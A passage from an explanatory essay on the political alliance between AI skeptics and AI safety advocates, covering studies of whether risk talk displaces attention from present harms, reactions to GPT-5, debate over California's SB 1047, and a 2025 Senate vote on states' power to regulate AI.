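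Researchers have tried to measure whether such talk draws attention away from other harms. Häggström (2024) reviewed two early attempts in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*. Grunewald (2023) found that work on present harms gained attention and resources in the months after the pause letter and the extinction statement. In an experiment by Friedrich (2023), people who had first learned about AI safety concerns showed more support for dealing with present harms. The first result is weak because ChatGPT was drawing attention to every kind of AI problem that year. The experiment is better evidence about public opinion, but it can't show how a legislature with limited time would behave. In California, at least, legislators passed bills on both kinds of harm in 2024 and 2025.

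Häggström, who works mainly on AI safety, expected to find each side telling the other to be quiet. He concluded that such demands came overwhelmingly from people concerned with present harms.

### Do skeptics give lawmakers a reason to wait?

Safety advocates complain about the alliance too, because a politician who dislikes regulation can take a well-known scientist's claim that AI is overrated as a reason not to hurry. In August 2025, two days after OpenAI released GPT-5 and Marcus called it underwhelming, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, wrote that "doomer narratives" had been wrong because no company's AI was pulling far ahead of the others. Marcus replies that weak AI needs regulation too, because people already use it. This is logically sound, but his audience will find it much harder to remember than the claim that AI is overrated.

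Some opponents of SB 1047 worried instead that the alliance would change safety advocates. After the veto, the policy analyst Dean Ball warned them against an "unholy alliance" with unions and campaigners against misinformation. He noted that some of the bill's supporters did not believe in catastrophic risk and simply disliked AI. He feared that the alliance would pursue a broad attack on the technology rather than a narrow law about its worst dangers. Alexander replied that the two sides had moved closer for better reasons. Safety advocates had begun to worry about AI-assisted bioterrorism and inequality as well as runaway AI, and some socialists had decided that AI was more powerful than they had thought.

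Nathan Robinson, the editor of Current Affairs, once considered most claims about AI to be hype. After using AI systems, he found them "very powerful" and supported safety legislation. His change of mind suggests that some skeptics, unlike Marcus, want less regulation while they think AI is weak.

### Evidence that the alliance changed anything

Skeptics and safety advocates worked together on SB 1047, which had a wide range of supporters and passed with large majorities before the governor vetoed it. By Alexander's account, Wiener got the idea for the bill from conversations with young researchers and entrepreneurs in San Francisco. No legislator is known to have voted for it because a skeptic supported it. Marcus's support may have reassured people who thought the bill was based on science fiction, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

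Insiders seem to have had more effect on public attention. Johnston cites polling by Blue Rose Research in which AI's importance to the public rose more in the week after Coxon's resignation than over the previous year. Even so, the only result within the month was a voluntary accord.

The Senate vote of July 2025 is the best example of a broad alliance getting what it wanted, though the governors and attorneys general probably mattered more than the skeptics or safety advocates. The alliance's members also had an easier job than Wiener did, because they only had to agree that states should keep the power to regulate AI and could postpone their disagreements about how to use that power.
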